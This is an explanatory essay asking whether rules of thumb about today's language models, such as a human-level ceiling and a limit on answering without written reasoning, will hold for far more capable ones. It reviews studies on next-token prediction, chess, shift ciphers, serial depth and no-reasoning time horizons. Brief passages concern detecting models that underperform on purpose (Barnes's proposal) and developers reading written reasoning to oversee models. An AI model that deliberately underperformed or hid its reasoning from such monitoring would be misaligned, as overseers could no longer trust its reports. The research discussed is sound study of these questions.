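# Will rules of thumb about today's language models hold for far more capable ones?

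## The rule of thumb and the worry about it

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its competitors, writes text by estimating the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. People who use, study or regulate these models often have to guess what one can do before anyone has tested it. They often do this by asking what an ordinary person could do, or by extending the trend in earlier models' results. Both methods are rules of thumb, which people trust because they have worked so far, without knowing why they work. That record doesn't settle whether they will keep working for far more capable models.

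### How developers build a language model

Much of the cost of building a model goes into pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares the task to autocomplete. As the model makes predictions, the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next word gets a higher probability in similar contexts. Nobody programs in grammar or geography, and the model learns what it knows of them because that knowledge helps it predict the next word.

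A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, even an instruction, so it may follow a request for a recipe with another request. Developers and users can get around this in several ways. They can word the prompt (the text given to the model) so that the natural continuation is the answer they want, as in Bowman's example, "The translation of 'cat' in French is". They can train the model further on good answers written by people. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, someone or something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is less demanding than writing answers for the model to copy, because the scorer only has to recognise a better result.

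Scale is the size of a training run, measured in parameters, data and computation. Its effect can be seen in three OpenAI models that, by Bowman's account, hardly differ in design. The original GPT could label simple texts but could not generally write coherent ones. GPT-2 wrote reasonably good prose. GPT-3, which took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train as the original GPT, was useful across a wide range of language tasks. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller training runs, predict how a larger model's average error will fall, but they mostly do not predict which skills it will gain. Bowman therefore describes a laboratory that trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box". Researchers appear to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could pick up a new task from a handful of examples. They took several more months, with the model already in public use, to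 find that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### The rule and its five forms

The central rule is that a model which nobody has specially trained for a task can do roughly what an untrained person could do, meaning someone with ordinary education and no special practice in the task at hand. Such a person can summarise a letter and cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, so one expects the model to manage the summary and fail at the multiplication. In use, the comparison takes five forms:

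- A ceiling on ability: a model that learned from human writing will not do better than humans.
- A limit on what the model can do at a glance: if a person would have to stop and think, the model cannot answer without writing out intermediate steps.
- A test of whether a prompt is clear: if a person without background could follow it, so can the model, and if they would be lost, so will the model.
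- A standard for judging output: an ordinary reader can tell whether the model has done the work well.
- A limit on novices: a model cannot carry an untrained person through work that needs an expert.

An earlier version of the "glance" form predates today's chatbots. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Now* (2016), written for executives and published by Harvard Business School Publishing, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng proposed that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it. He had in mind software that learns to label inputs, such as a photo tagger trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. His rule identifies tasks that AI can probably do and leaves open whether it can do tasks that take a person longer, though it is easy to misremember the rule as a limit.

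*Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, currently recommends the prompt test, which means showing a prompt to a colleague who has minimal context on the task, on the grounds that if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. The guide also cautions that when a technique names a specific model, readers should treat it as measured on that model and check it again before applying it to another. The prompt test names no specific model, so the caution does not formally apply to it.

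In a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, Beth Barnes used the comparison with humans as a way to detect models that perform worse than they can. She proposed that one sign of this is that rewording a task, for instance by turning a question into a passage to complete, improves the model's answers even though it would not help a human. The new wording adds no information about the task, so the improvement must come from an ability the model already had but was not using.

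Barnes also listed what the largest models of the day could and could not do, which allows a fair early check on the rule. The rule fits her view that the models were unlikely to manage mental arithmetic beyond a few digits or to know facts that appear only a few times on the internet, since an untrained person would do no better. But she thought them just as unlikely to remember what had happened to which character several paragraphs earlier, or to reason about physical objects in unusual situations, and most people can do both. She credited the models with almost perfect English spelling, punctuation and grammar, which many educated adults lack. So the rule was already rough in 2021, overestimating the models at some tasks and underestimating them at others.

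In a follow-up, *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models*, Barnes suggested that researchers with long experience of the models list their best guesses about what the models can do, and that contractors use those lists to judge whether a model is doing as well as it could. She expected many cases to stay ambiguous, and she noted that a good result on her measure might require little progress on supervising systems beyond human abilities.

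Extending a curve involves the same kind of inference as comparing a model with an untrained person. Someone plots scores against scale or release date, fits a line through the models already tested, and reads off a value for one that does not exist yet. The curve gives a trend rather than a fixed reference point, but both methods involve drawing conclusions about one set of systems from evidence about another.

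### Why the rule has worked, and how it could stop working

Unsurprisingly, a program fitted to human text resembles the people who wrote it. In *LLM Catapult*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, calls language models "by far the most human-like AI software ever created", with similarly human strengths and weaknesses. He also lists anomalies. Neural networks, which include language models, seem to need several orders of magnitude more data than a person does to learn, which suggests that they may behave like people without working the same way underneath.

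The models' resemblance to people also never implied a resemblance to *untrained* people in particular. Chemists and tax lawyers write a good deal of the world's text, and a perfect imitator of all of it would write like a chemist on one page and a tax lawyer on the next. Bowman observes that the models train on far more text than any human sees, and that reinforcement learning then rewards them for results that no human has had to demonstrate. He compares this with the methods that produced superhuman play at the board game Go. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper addressed to business strategists, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. It holds that mastering patterns in existing text becomes a weakness when the goal is a strategic or scientific breakthrough. Both sides agree that the models learned from people, but that does not settle their disagreement about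 whether recombination and reward can take a model beyond the material it learned from.

Tests have also encouraged the comparison between models and people, because most were written for people. A human exam can be short because human skills go together, so a candidate who can analyse a contract in the exam can presumably read a lease. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that this inference breaks down for AI, which can do excellently on some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. A model and a person with the same mark may therefore have quite different abilities outside the test. This did limited damage while models were doing small, familiar tasks. As models become more capable, people give them work such as reading thousands of pages at a sitting, where there is no ordinary human performance to compare with.

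The remaining reason the rule worked, and the one that seems to me to give it the least credit, is that the models were weak. Any upper limit holds for a system that is far below it. A survey of a thousand ten-year-olds would strongly support the rule that children are shorter than their parents, but we couldn't use it to predict whether the same children would still be shorter at twenty. Similarly, a long record of models failing where untrained people fail fits two hypotheses equally well, that human ability is a limit for models and that the models had not reached it yet. By 2023 this weakness had begun to disappear. Bowman reports that GPT-4 outperformed qualified humans on many graduate and professional examinations, and he counts arithmetic, one of the weak points on Barnes's list, among the abilities that have improved abruptly with scale.

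Experienced forecasters also underestimated how quickly models would improve. Bowman describes a competition, organised in the summer of 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted how well the best models would do on two specific tasks in each of the next four years. They had access to experts, extensive evidence and a cash incentive. One year later, the results had substantially exceeded what the forecasters collectively thought possible for 2024. Two tasks are a small sample, but the forecasters erred in the direction that the case of the ten-year-olds would suggest.

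None of this shows that all five forms must fail. The prompt test rests partly on a fact that scale does not change, which is that no reader can find the date of a meeting in a prompt that leaves it out. A ceiling on ability has no such support. There is also a more general argument that larger systems differ from smaller ones in kind as well as in degree, which would make every rule learned on small systems doubtful.

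### What two hundred failures can establish

To see how strongly a record without exceptions supports the rule, suppose a tester collects 200 tasks that untrained people fail, and a model fails all of them too. An exception would be a task that the model can do but untrained people cannot. Let *p* be the share of exceptions in the population of tasks the tester drew from. If the draws were random and independent, the chance of finding no exceptions in 200 tasks is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰.

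That chance shrinks as *p* grows. Setting it equal to 5% and solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.49%. Statisticians approximate this with the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the exception rate at 95% confidence at about 3/*n* after *n* tries without an exception, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 200 tries, the limit is 1.5%. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 1.5% or more, 200 tries without an exception would happen less than 5% of the time.

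This result is respectable but narrow. A rate of 1.5% still allows 150 exceptions among 10,000 tasks. The limit also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks were really 20 puzzles in ten close variants each, the tester would have something nearer to 20 observations, and the limit would rise to about 15%. The limit covers only kinds of task that somebody has thought of, since a tester can't sample from any others. And a failure may be due to the prompt rather than the model's ability. A tester who gave GPT-3 hard problems in its first months and demanded immediate answers would have recorded failures on some that the same model could solve by writing out its reasoning.

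The most serious limit is that the 1.5% applies only to the model that was tested. A successor with a hundred times the computation has its own exception rate, and the 200 failures put no limit on it. More testing of the old model wouldn't help, because even 2,000 failures would only lower the old model's figure to 0.15%. Applying the figure to the successor requires assuming that the exception rate changes slowly with scale. Bowman gives a reason to doubt that assumption, which is that a model often fails consistently at a task that another model, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well.

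### "Galaxy-brain"

The informal name for this worry comes from "Galaxy Brain", an internet joke that began on Reddit as a series of pictures in which a brain grows larger and brighter from panel to panel, each beside a statement. *Galaxy Brain*, an entry in the online meme catalogue Know Your Meme, notes that people mostly use the series ironically, giving the grandest brain to the thing they mean to mock. The Daily Dot's *Galaxy Brain meme explains 2017* describes a series of increasingly smart opinions, the last of which has gone "totally around the bend". People soon used the adjective without the pictures, and Wiktionary's *galaxy brain* defines it as "seemingly profound, but actually absurd". Its example comes from the House of Commons in 2022, where Ed Miliband applied the term to whoever had thought of winning a vote on fracking by turning it into a vote on the Prime Minister.

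Writers on AI have mainly used "galaxy-brained" to describe people's thinking. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a respected researcher's attempt to make AI safe through "galaxy-brained math proofs". When applied to the failures of AI systems themselves, the term is informal and has no agreed definition. The useful sense here is a failure that appears only when a system is far more capable than those on which people tested a rule. Such a failure doesn't require anything absurd to happen inside the system, which may be working very well even though somebody's expectation of it is wrong.

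The slang can also be used against the worry. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says a style of argument has "galaxy brain resistance" if people can't easily abuse it to reach a conclusion they had already chosen. In the 2025 essay where he uses the term, which the online forum post *Galaxy brain resistance* quotes and summarises, he argues that if an argument can justify anything, it implies nothing. "It may all be different at larger scale" does poorly by that standard, since anyone can say it of any rule and no result from a small model could refute it. It becomes a serious objection when someone names the particular support that a rule loses and roughly the level of ability at which that happens.

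## Predicting text: are human abilities a ceiling?

Quite small language models overtook people at predicting text several years ago, so human ability is not a ceiling on prediction. Yet of the five forms of the rule, the ceiling on ability is probably the easiest to believe. A language model learns from what people wrote, so it should improve quickly while it lags behind them and level off once it has caught up. If that were right, training on human writing would never produce a far more capable model, and much of the worry about such models would go away. The result about prediction concerns only one meaning of "ability", which could also mean how good the text is when the model writes, for instance whether its chess moves win games.

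### How well people predict the next token

Before 2022, a commonly cited comparison that showed people predicting text much better than language models relied on an extrapolated figure for humans. It used perplexity, a measure of a predictor's uncertainty in which lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means that the predictor is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A 2020 presentation gave people a perplexity of around 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences looked, but didn't predict any text. The researchers then fitted a cubic curve to the results for some weak models and extended it far past the best of them to get a value for humans.

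Shlegeris and colleagues instead had people predict the next token, as the models do. In their first experiment, a website took each participant through a random passage of OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and asked at every token for the most likely next one before revealing the answer. Sixty people took part at $30 an hour. Some were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory, and the rest were members of a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses, with an average accuracy of 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1/1,400 as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every human participant.

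People may have scored lower because they have no feel for where a model's vocabulary splits words. Practice didn't help much, since the seven players who made more than 500 guesses (roughly five hours of play) still scored between 26% and 32%. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell whether it narrowed because word fragments had confused people or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. Some of the 27-point gap with GPT-3 may therefore come from the game's format.

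Guessing the top token also leaves out most of what a model learns to do, which is to spread probability sensibly over everything that could come next. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so the second experiment worked from ratios. Players saw up to 120 tokens of a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one that a small model, GPT-2 small, had generated. They said how likely each was to be the real one, on an 11-step scale from 1% to 99%. If h(y) is the probability that a person gives the real token *y*, and h(x) the probability they give any token *x* in the vocabulary, then

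h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

because the probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, someone who thought each of the two wrong ones half as likely as the real one would supply ratios of 1, ½ and ½. These add up to 2, so the real token gets a probability of 1/2. The full sum has about 50,000 terms, but unlikely tokens add almost nothing to it. The researchers therefore estimated it from a handful of alternatives, and weighted each answer to correct for how often GPT-2 small would propose that alternative.

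Fifty-four people took part, and their 1,640 comparisons produced an estimate that human perplexity is higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less certain than the first because the method treats all players as if they shared one set of probabilities, it is very sensitive to poor calibration, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues claim to have reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but not a precise figure.

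Research on reading supports the same conclusion. People read predictable words faster, so a model with the same expectations as a reader should be able to predict how long the reader spends on each word. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) describe how better language models used to predict reading times more accurately, but in studies from around 2022 they did so less accurately. The newer models find upcoming words much more predictable than readers do, which Oh and Linzen attribute to memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born can't predict "Tupelo" in a sentence about his birthplace. Models also remember words from many pages earlier almost perfectly.

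None of this made GPT-2 a good writer. As Shlegeris and colleagues point out, a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and notice details that don't affect the text's coherence.

### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The experiments show that prediction can exceed human level, but not how far it can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text isn't capped at human intelligence, or even at the intelligence of the cleverest person who wrote some of it.

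One of his examples uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a string of characters and that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose a web page gives a hash and then the text it came from. Whoever made the page chose the text, ran the function and pasted the hash above the text, which takes a few seconds. A model reading from the beginning meets the hash first and would have to reverse the function to predict the text. It would face the same kind of difficulty with a list of numbers, each followed by the two large primes that multiply to give it.

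Ordinary text can be hard to predict for similar reasons. The results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the experiment, and a news report depends on what happened that day. People also spend hours or days writing passages that a model has to predict one token at a time, with limited computation for each token. In all these cases, being as intelligent as the writer isn't enough to predict the next word.

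In a long comment beneath the post, one reader accepts the conclusion but objects to the argument for it. The commenter argues that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly reveals very little about what a system with limited resources will learn from it. Human brains are predictors too, and predicting perfectly what reaches our eyes would take as much understanding of the universe as predicting the internet perfectly. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but the impossibility of the task reveals nothing about their abilities. The hash example has the same weakness. Another commenter expects that a real GPT model would write a meaningless hash followed by an unrelated text, because training gives it no useful reward for anything cleverer.

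*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise compares the model's next token with the next piece of information from a person's senses. It calls the emphasis on next-token prediction a confusion of levels.

Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who think training on human text prevents a model from learning abilities that humans lack. The commenter agreed that it doesn't, and the hash example seems enough to show this. But the example only removes a reason to expect a ceiling. How good a predictor becomes in practice depends on its size, its data and what it learns in training.

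### A superb actor in an average part

Even if prediction becomes vastly superhuman, a user who gives the model the start of a human text will still get a likely continuation, which is more human writing. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can predict your mistakes well enough to play you on stage, and he rightly says that she need not be as error-prone as you. But the audience hears only the mistakes, because her own abilities, such as working out what sort of person you are from a few lines, don't show up in what her character knows.

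Roger Dearnaley (2023) argued for a limit on this difference in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively.) He imagines a model large enough to simulate a person with an IQ of 1,000, though he doesn't take that number very seriously as a measurement. He argues that the model would never do so with pretraining alone, because no such person wrote any of its training text. It would instead produce an "exquisitely accurate portrayal of a very average human".

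Dearnaley allows for some superhuman feats. Groups of people produce Wikipedia articles and scientific papers through many rounds of editing, and he expects a very capable model could write one in a single pass. He also thinks that prompting and further training might take a model beyond the level of its training examples, perhaps to an IQ of about 240, though he admits this is a guess. He thinks going further would require a new body of text, at least as large as the internet, from writers at the new level, and that producing it would become more expensive at every step.

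Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, gives a different reason to expect a limit. He argues that models acquire skills because the skills help them understand text. People shaped language with the abilities they had, so human abilities should be enough to understand it. He concludes that a model can probably learn from text only the abilities of the people who wrote it, and that we shouldn't expect abilities unknown to humankind. This limit applies to the kinds of ability a model can acquire, and Nolfi accepts that a model could still outperform any individual by combining the knowledge of many people and by processing long sequences without losing information.

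Nolfi's argument is doubtful where it moves from understanding text to predicting it. Human abilities are enough to understand the results section of a paper. But the numbers in it are measurements of nature, so a model that could predict them would be doing something the researchers could not do without an experiment.

A more cautious version of the ceiling argument is that progress may slow around human ability. While a model writes worse than people do, getting closer to human text improves almost everything it does. Once it writes about as well as the best of its training data, that source of improvement runs out, and further gains have to come from somewhere else. On this view, extending the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-4 far past human ability is unreliable, because the cause of that trend will have stopped working.

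### When a model outplays its teachers

Chess is a good test of whether a model can outperform the people it copies, because every player has a rating. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter models on games from Lichess, a free chess site with records of about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the written record of a game without being given a board, the rules or any player's rating.

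Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty, and lost a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player whose games they were trained on, but the 1500 model did no better than the players in its training data.

The improvement appeared only when the researchers turned down the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the probability it assigns to that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a model at temperature 1 can't outperform the best player it learned from. A model that perfectly copies a mixture of players gets the average of their scores, which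 can't be higher than the best player's score.

At a temperature near 0, the model's move is in effect decided by a vote among the players. Suppose that in some position players find the best move 40% of the time and split the other 60% evenly among six blunders. A model that copies them faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most popular move finds it every time, because each blunder gets only 10% of the vote.

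If three independent judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). A majority vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time.

That calculation depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose they all learned the same misconception at school, and it makes them all wrong on the same 30% of questions. If each is right six times in seven on the rest, each still scores 60% overall, but the majority can't do better than 70%, however many judges vote. The effect can be worse in chess. If the 60% of choices that are wrong in the position above are all the same mistake, that mistake is the most popular move. A low-temperature model would then play it every time, and would do better by copying a player at random.

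Zhang and colleagues suspect that something like this held back their strongest model. Scattered mistakes may be roughly what separates a player rated 1000 from one rated 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to measure, moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating cutoffs, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The gains were also uneven, as one would expect if voting mainly removes occasional blunders. For the 1000 model, a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average and by more than five in some positions.

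So a model can beat every one of its teachers by imitation alone, which refutes the ceiling as people usually state it. But in the idealised version, voting can only select a move that some of the players already make. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that the effect offers no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

Voting may not be the only way for a model to surpass its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from "skill selection" and "skill generalization", which the paper studies with simulated experts who each know different things. Generalization seems the most important of the three for whether human abilities are a ceiling, since removing errors or choosing between experts still requires that somebody had the answer. In the paper's experiments, as in the chess study,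 diverse training data helped the model surpass its sources.

### Mistakes that people would not make

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that models also fail at some tasks an ordinary person can do by following a set procedure, which suggests that models are not simply people with better memories. The researchers predicted where models would fail by considering what pretraining rewards.

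The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, so a person who can decode one message can presumably decode any other, whatever it says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Many of the improbable messages were nonsense, which might slow a person down too. But the models also made mistakes on grammatical sentences with one unexpected word. For example, GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" in a sentence about people's names being "chanted for security reasons".

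McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to how well the answer fits the code times how probable the answer was to begin with. For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so the second factor makes no difference. A model's reading of the code is slightly noisy, so the second factor matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "chanted" fits the code nine times as well as "changed", but "changed" is twenty times as common in such a sentence. The product favours "changed" by 20 to 9, and the model writes the wrong word.

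By the same reasoning, models should do worse on tasks that are rare online, even when they are no harder than common ones. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly when the letters were shifted by 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common shifts on the internet, and less than 3% for every other shift. McCoy and colleagues found similar effects repeatedly across five models and eleven tasks. For example, GPT-4's accuracy at swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it fell from 83% to 2% as the answers became less probable.

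These tests mostly asked for an answer straight away, without written reasoning, and the researchers say they are comparing easier and harder cases, not claiming that models are incapable of the hard ones. The tests left open whether a model trained to reason would have the same weakness. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of them on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on its hardest messages as GPT-4 had done on its easier ones, but the gap between hard and easy was no smaller in percentage points.

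o1 still had more trouble with rare tasks than with common ones, though its accuracy did not always show it. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but the second-letter version took far more reasoning tokens. Differences in accuracy reappeared on harder versions of other tasks. For instance, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

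The tests used a version of o1 from September 2024, so the scores are no guide to what the best models can do now. They are more useful as a warning about how to test models. A tendency left over from pretraining persisted through a change in training that greatly improved overall performance, but the easier tests didn't reveal it because the scores were too close to 100%. Someone who ran only those tests and assumed that a model with human-level scores has human weaknesses would have missed it.

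### Training on results

The argument for a ceiling is based on a system that learns to reproduce human text. That premise also fails for o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, where a successful attempt need not look like anything a person would write.

Nolfi drew this contrast himself, comparing language models with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by trial and error, playing against itself, and found strategies that human players had not known. He thought such a system could find a potentially unlimited range of solutions. In 2023 he described language models as different because they take in text passively and don't learn by trial and error. But when a developer has a language model attempt thousands of mathematics problems and trains it on the successful attempts, the model does learn to solve those problems by trial and error.

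Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts, using an approach that almost nobody takes in its training text. The approach's low probability is accurate as a prediction of what people write, so more pretraining on the same kind of text would not push the model to use it more often. Lowering the temperature would make the approach even rarer, because it favours the most popular one. But if the model makes 5,000 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once. A program that checks answers can pick out the successes, and training on them then makes the unusual approach more likely, regardless of how often people use it.

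This only works if the model sometimes succeeds and something can recognise when it has. Dearnaley therefore added a postscript to his essay, making what he called a significant exception for mathematics, physical actions in simulated environments and perhaps coding, where software can check an attempt quickly and using few resources. Proof checkers such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof if someone writes it out in enough detail. Dearnaley thought performance in these areas might rise far above human level, but he doubted that the method would extend to every field. He suggested that superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before equally capable AI scientists in fields where it takes much longer to find out whether research is correct and valuable.

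## Answering without written reasoning

According to the "glance" form of the rule, a model that has to answer at once, without the written reasoning that OpenAI trained o1 to produce, can't do anything that would make a person stop and think. This was roughly true of GPT-3, and there is a mathematical reason to think some such limit must exist. But the best models of 2026 can often immediately answer questions that take a person several minutes, so the rule sets the limit too low.

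### Where the rule came from

Ng illustrated his 2016 one-second rule with tasks such as checking security video for suspicious behaviour and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He did not claim that AI would fail at tasks that take people longer.

Early users of GPT-3 came closer to claiming that. They noticed that human writing often leaves out the thinking behind it. For example, a page may give a difficult exam question and then its answer, but not the ten minutes of thinking in between. GPT-3 did badly at such points. It could continue a story fluently, but on some multiple-choice tests that required the answer as the next token, it scored barely better than guessing.

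Writing out the steps often helped, but the model still had to be capable of each step. When one user defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)), GPT-3 wrote out some working and got 27 instead of 81.

### One pass through the layers

A language model makes one forward pass to produce each token. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, some parts of a layer let each position draw on earlier positions, and others process each position separately. The model then converts the final layer's output into a probability for every possible next token.

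Each layer does a huge number of calculations in parallel, but the layers have to run in order. In a standard transformer, the developer fixes the number of layers before training, so a harder question doesn't get more of them. Information also moves only upward during a pass, so lower layers can't use an intermediate result that is ready only near the top.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit by counting the longest chain of simple operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. Adding two numbers takes one step. Adding four takes two steps, because a machine can add both pairs at the same time and then add the totals. In general, adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of four Google models they analysed, the number of steps in a pass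 is at most

4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the greatest length the model can handle, this comes to 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. The largest of the four models has about 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is 11,662 steps, only 2.6 times as many.

Written reasoning lifts the limit because every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. Suppose a text lists a series of swaps between five cups in a row. A model that writes down the new order after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time, however long the list is. A model that must answer at once has to combine all the swaps within a single pass. It can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, so that 64 swaps take six rounds instead of 64. But a long enough list will need more rounds than the layers can carry out.

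Theorists have made this argument precise. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without written reasoning inside a limited class of problems called TC⁰, roughly those that can be solved in a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. Following the cups is widely believed to lie outside that class, though nobody has proved it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can solve such problems if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that the model gains little power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length. It adds that a model able to represent a solution will not necessarily learn it.

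Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that this limit forces a model to write down part of any sufficiently long chain of reasoning. Developers depend on the limit when they read a model's written reasoning to see how it reached an answer.

The theory gives no reason to set the limit at one second of human thought, or any other length of time. Thousands of steps, each with a huge number of calculations in parallel, might be enough for a task that takes a person five minutes with a pencil. They might also be too few for a task that a person finds easy but that has to be done in strict order. We can only learn how the limit compares with human time by testing models on questions that people have also answered.

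### Minutes instead of seconds

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had models answer easy mathematics problems without written reasoning and compared their success with estimates of how long each problem would take a person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems estimated to take a person about 3.5 minutes.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises a much larger study, the June 2026 paper *Think Fast*. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", or written reasoning.) They and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on roughly 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The questions ranged from mathematics and coding to general knowledge and detecting sabotage. The researchers used prompts and output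 restrictions to keep the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, meaning it completed tasks that take people that long half the time. The human times assume that people may use a calculator, paper and pencil, so these tasks take much more work than a glance.

The study also measured difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on people. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing, tried each question eight times, and the researchers recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer about half the questions that took o3-mini 1,500 tokens, perhaps two pages of working. The researchers dropped any question that o3-mini never solved, but they say the other models rarely solved those without written reasoning.

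The time horizon of models answering without written reasoning, measured in minutes, has doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Estimates for individual subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days. When models may write out their reasoning, their horizon on software tasks has doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues say the two rates began to differ after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

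It would be a mistake to compare Greenblatt's 3.5 minutes with the three minutes in the later study and conclude that GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than an older model. He used only easy mathematics, while the later study pooled many kinds of question and obtained its human times differently. The choice of questions can change the result enormously, as a follow-up by members of the same project shows. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they ran 37 of the benchmarks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Some of the results, all without written reasoning, were:

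| Questions | GPT-5.5 correct | Astra correct | Astra's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (pattern puzzles on grids) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on grids) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

The researchers label the mathematics set "ryan_math", so it is presumably Greenblatt's. Astra's measured horizon is nearly a hundred times longer on those problems than on KenKen. The glance rule is roughly right for KenKen, probably because solving a grid involves trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it doesn't fit, which is hard to do in parallel.

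### What human minutes measure

Many of the human times are estimates. Ward and colleagues used recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials with people for others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest after showing it examples of real human times. If they keep only the questions with measured times, the doubling time hardly changes, at 349 days, but the confidence interval widens to between 166 and 1,883 days. The measured times therefore support the claim that the horizon is growing, but they are consistent with a doubling time anywhere from about six months to about five years.

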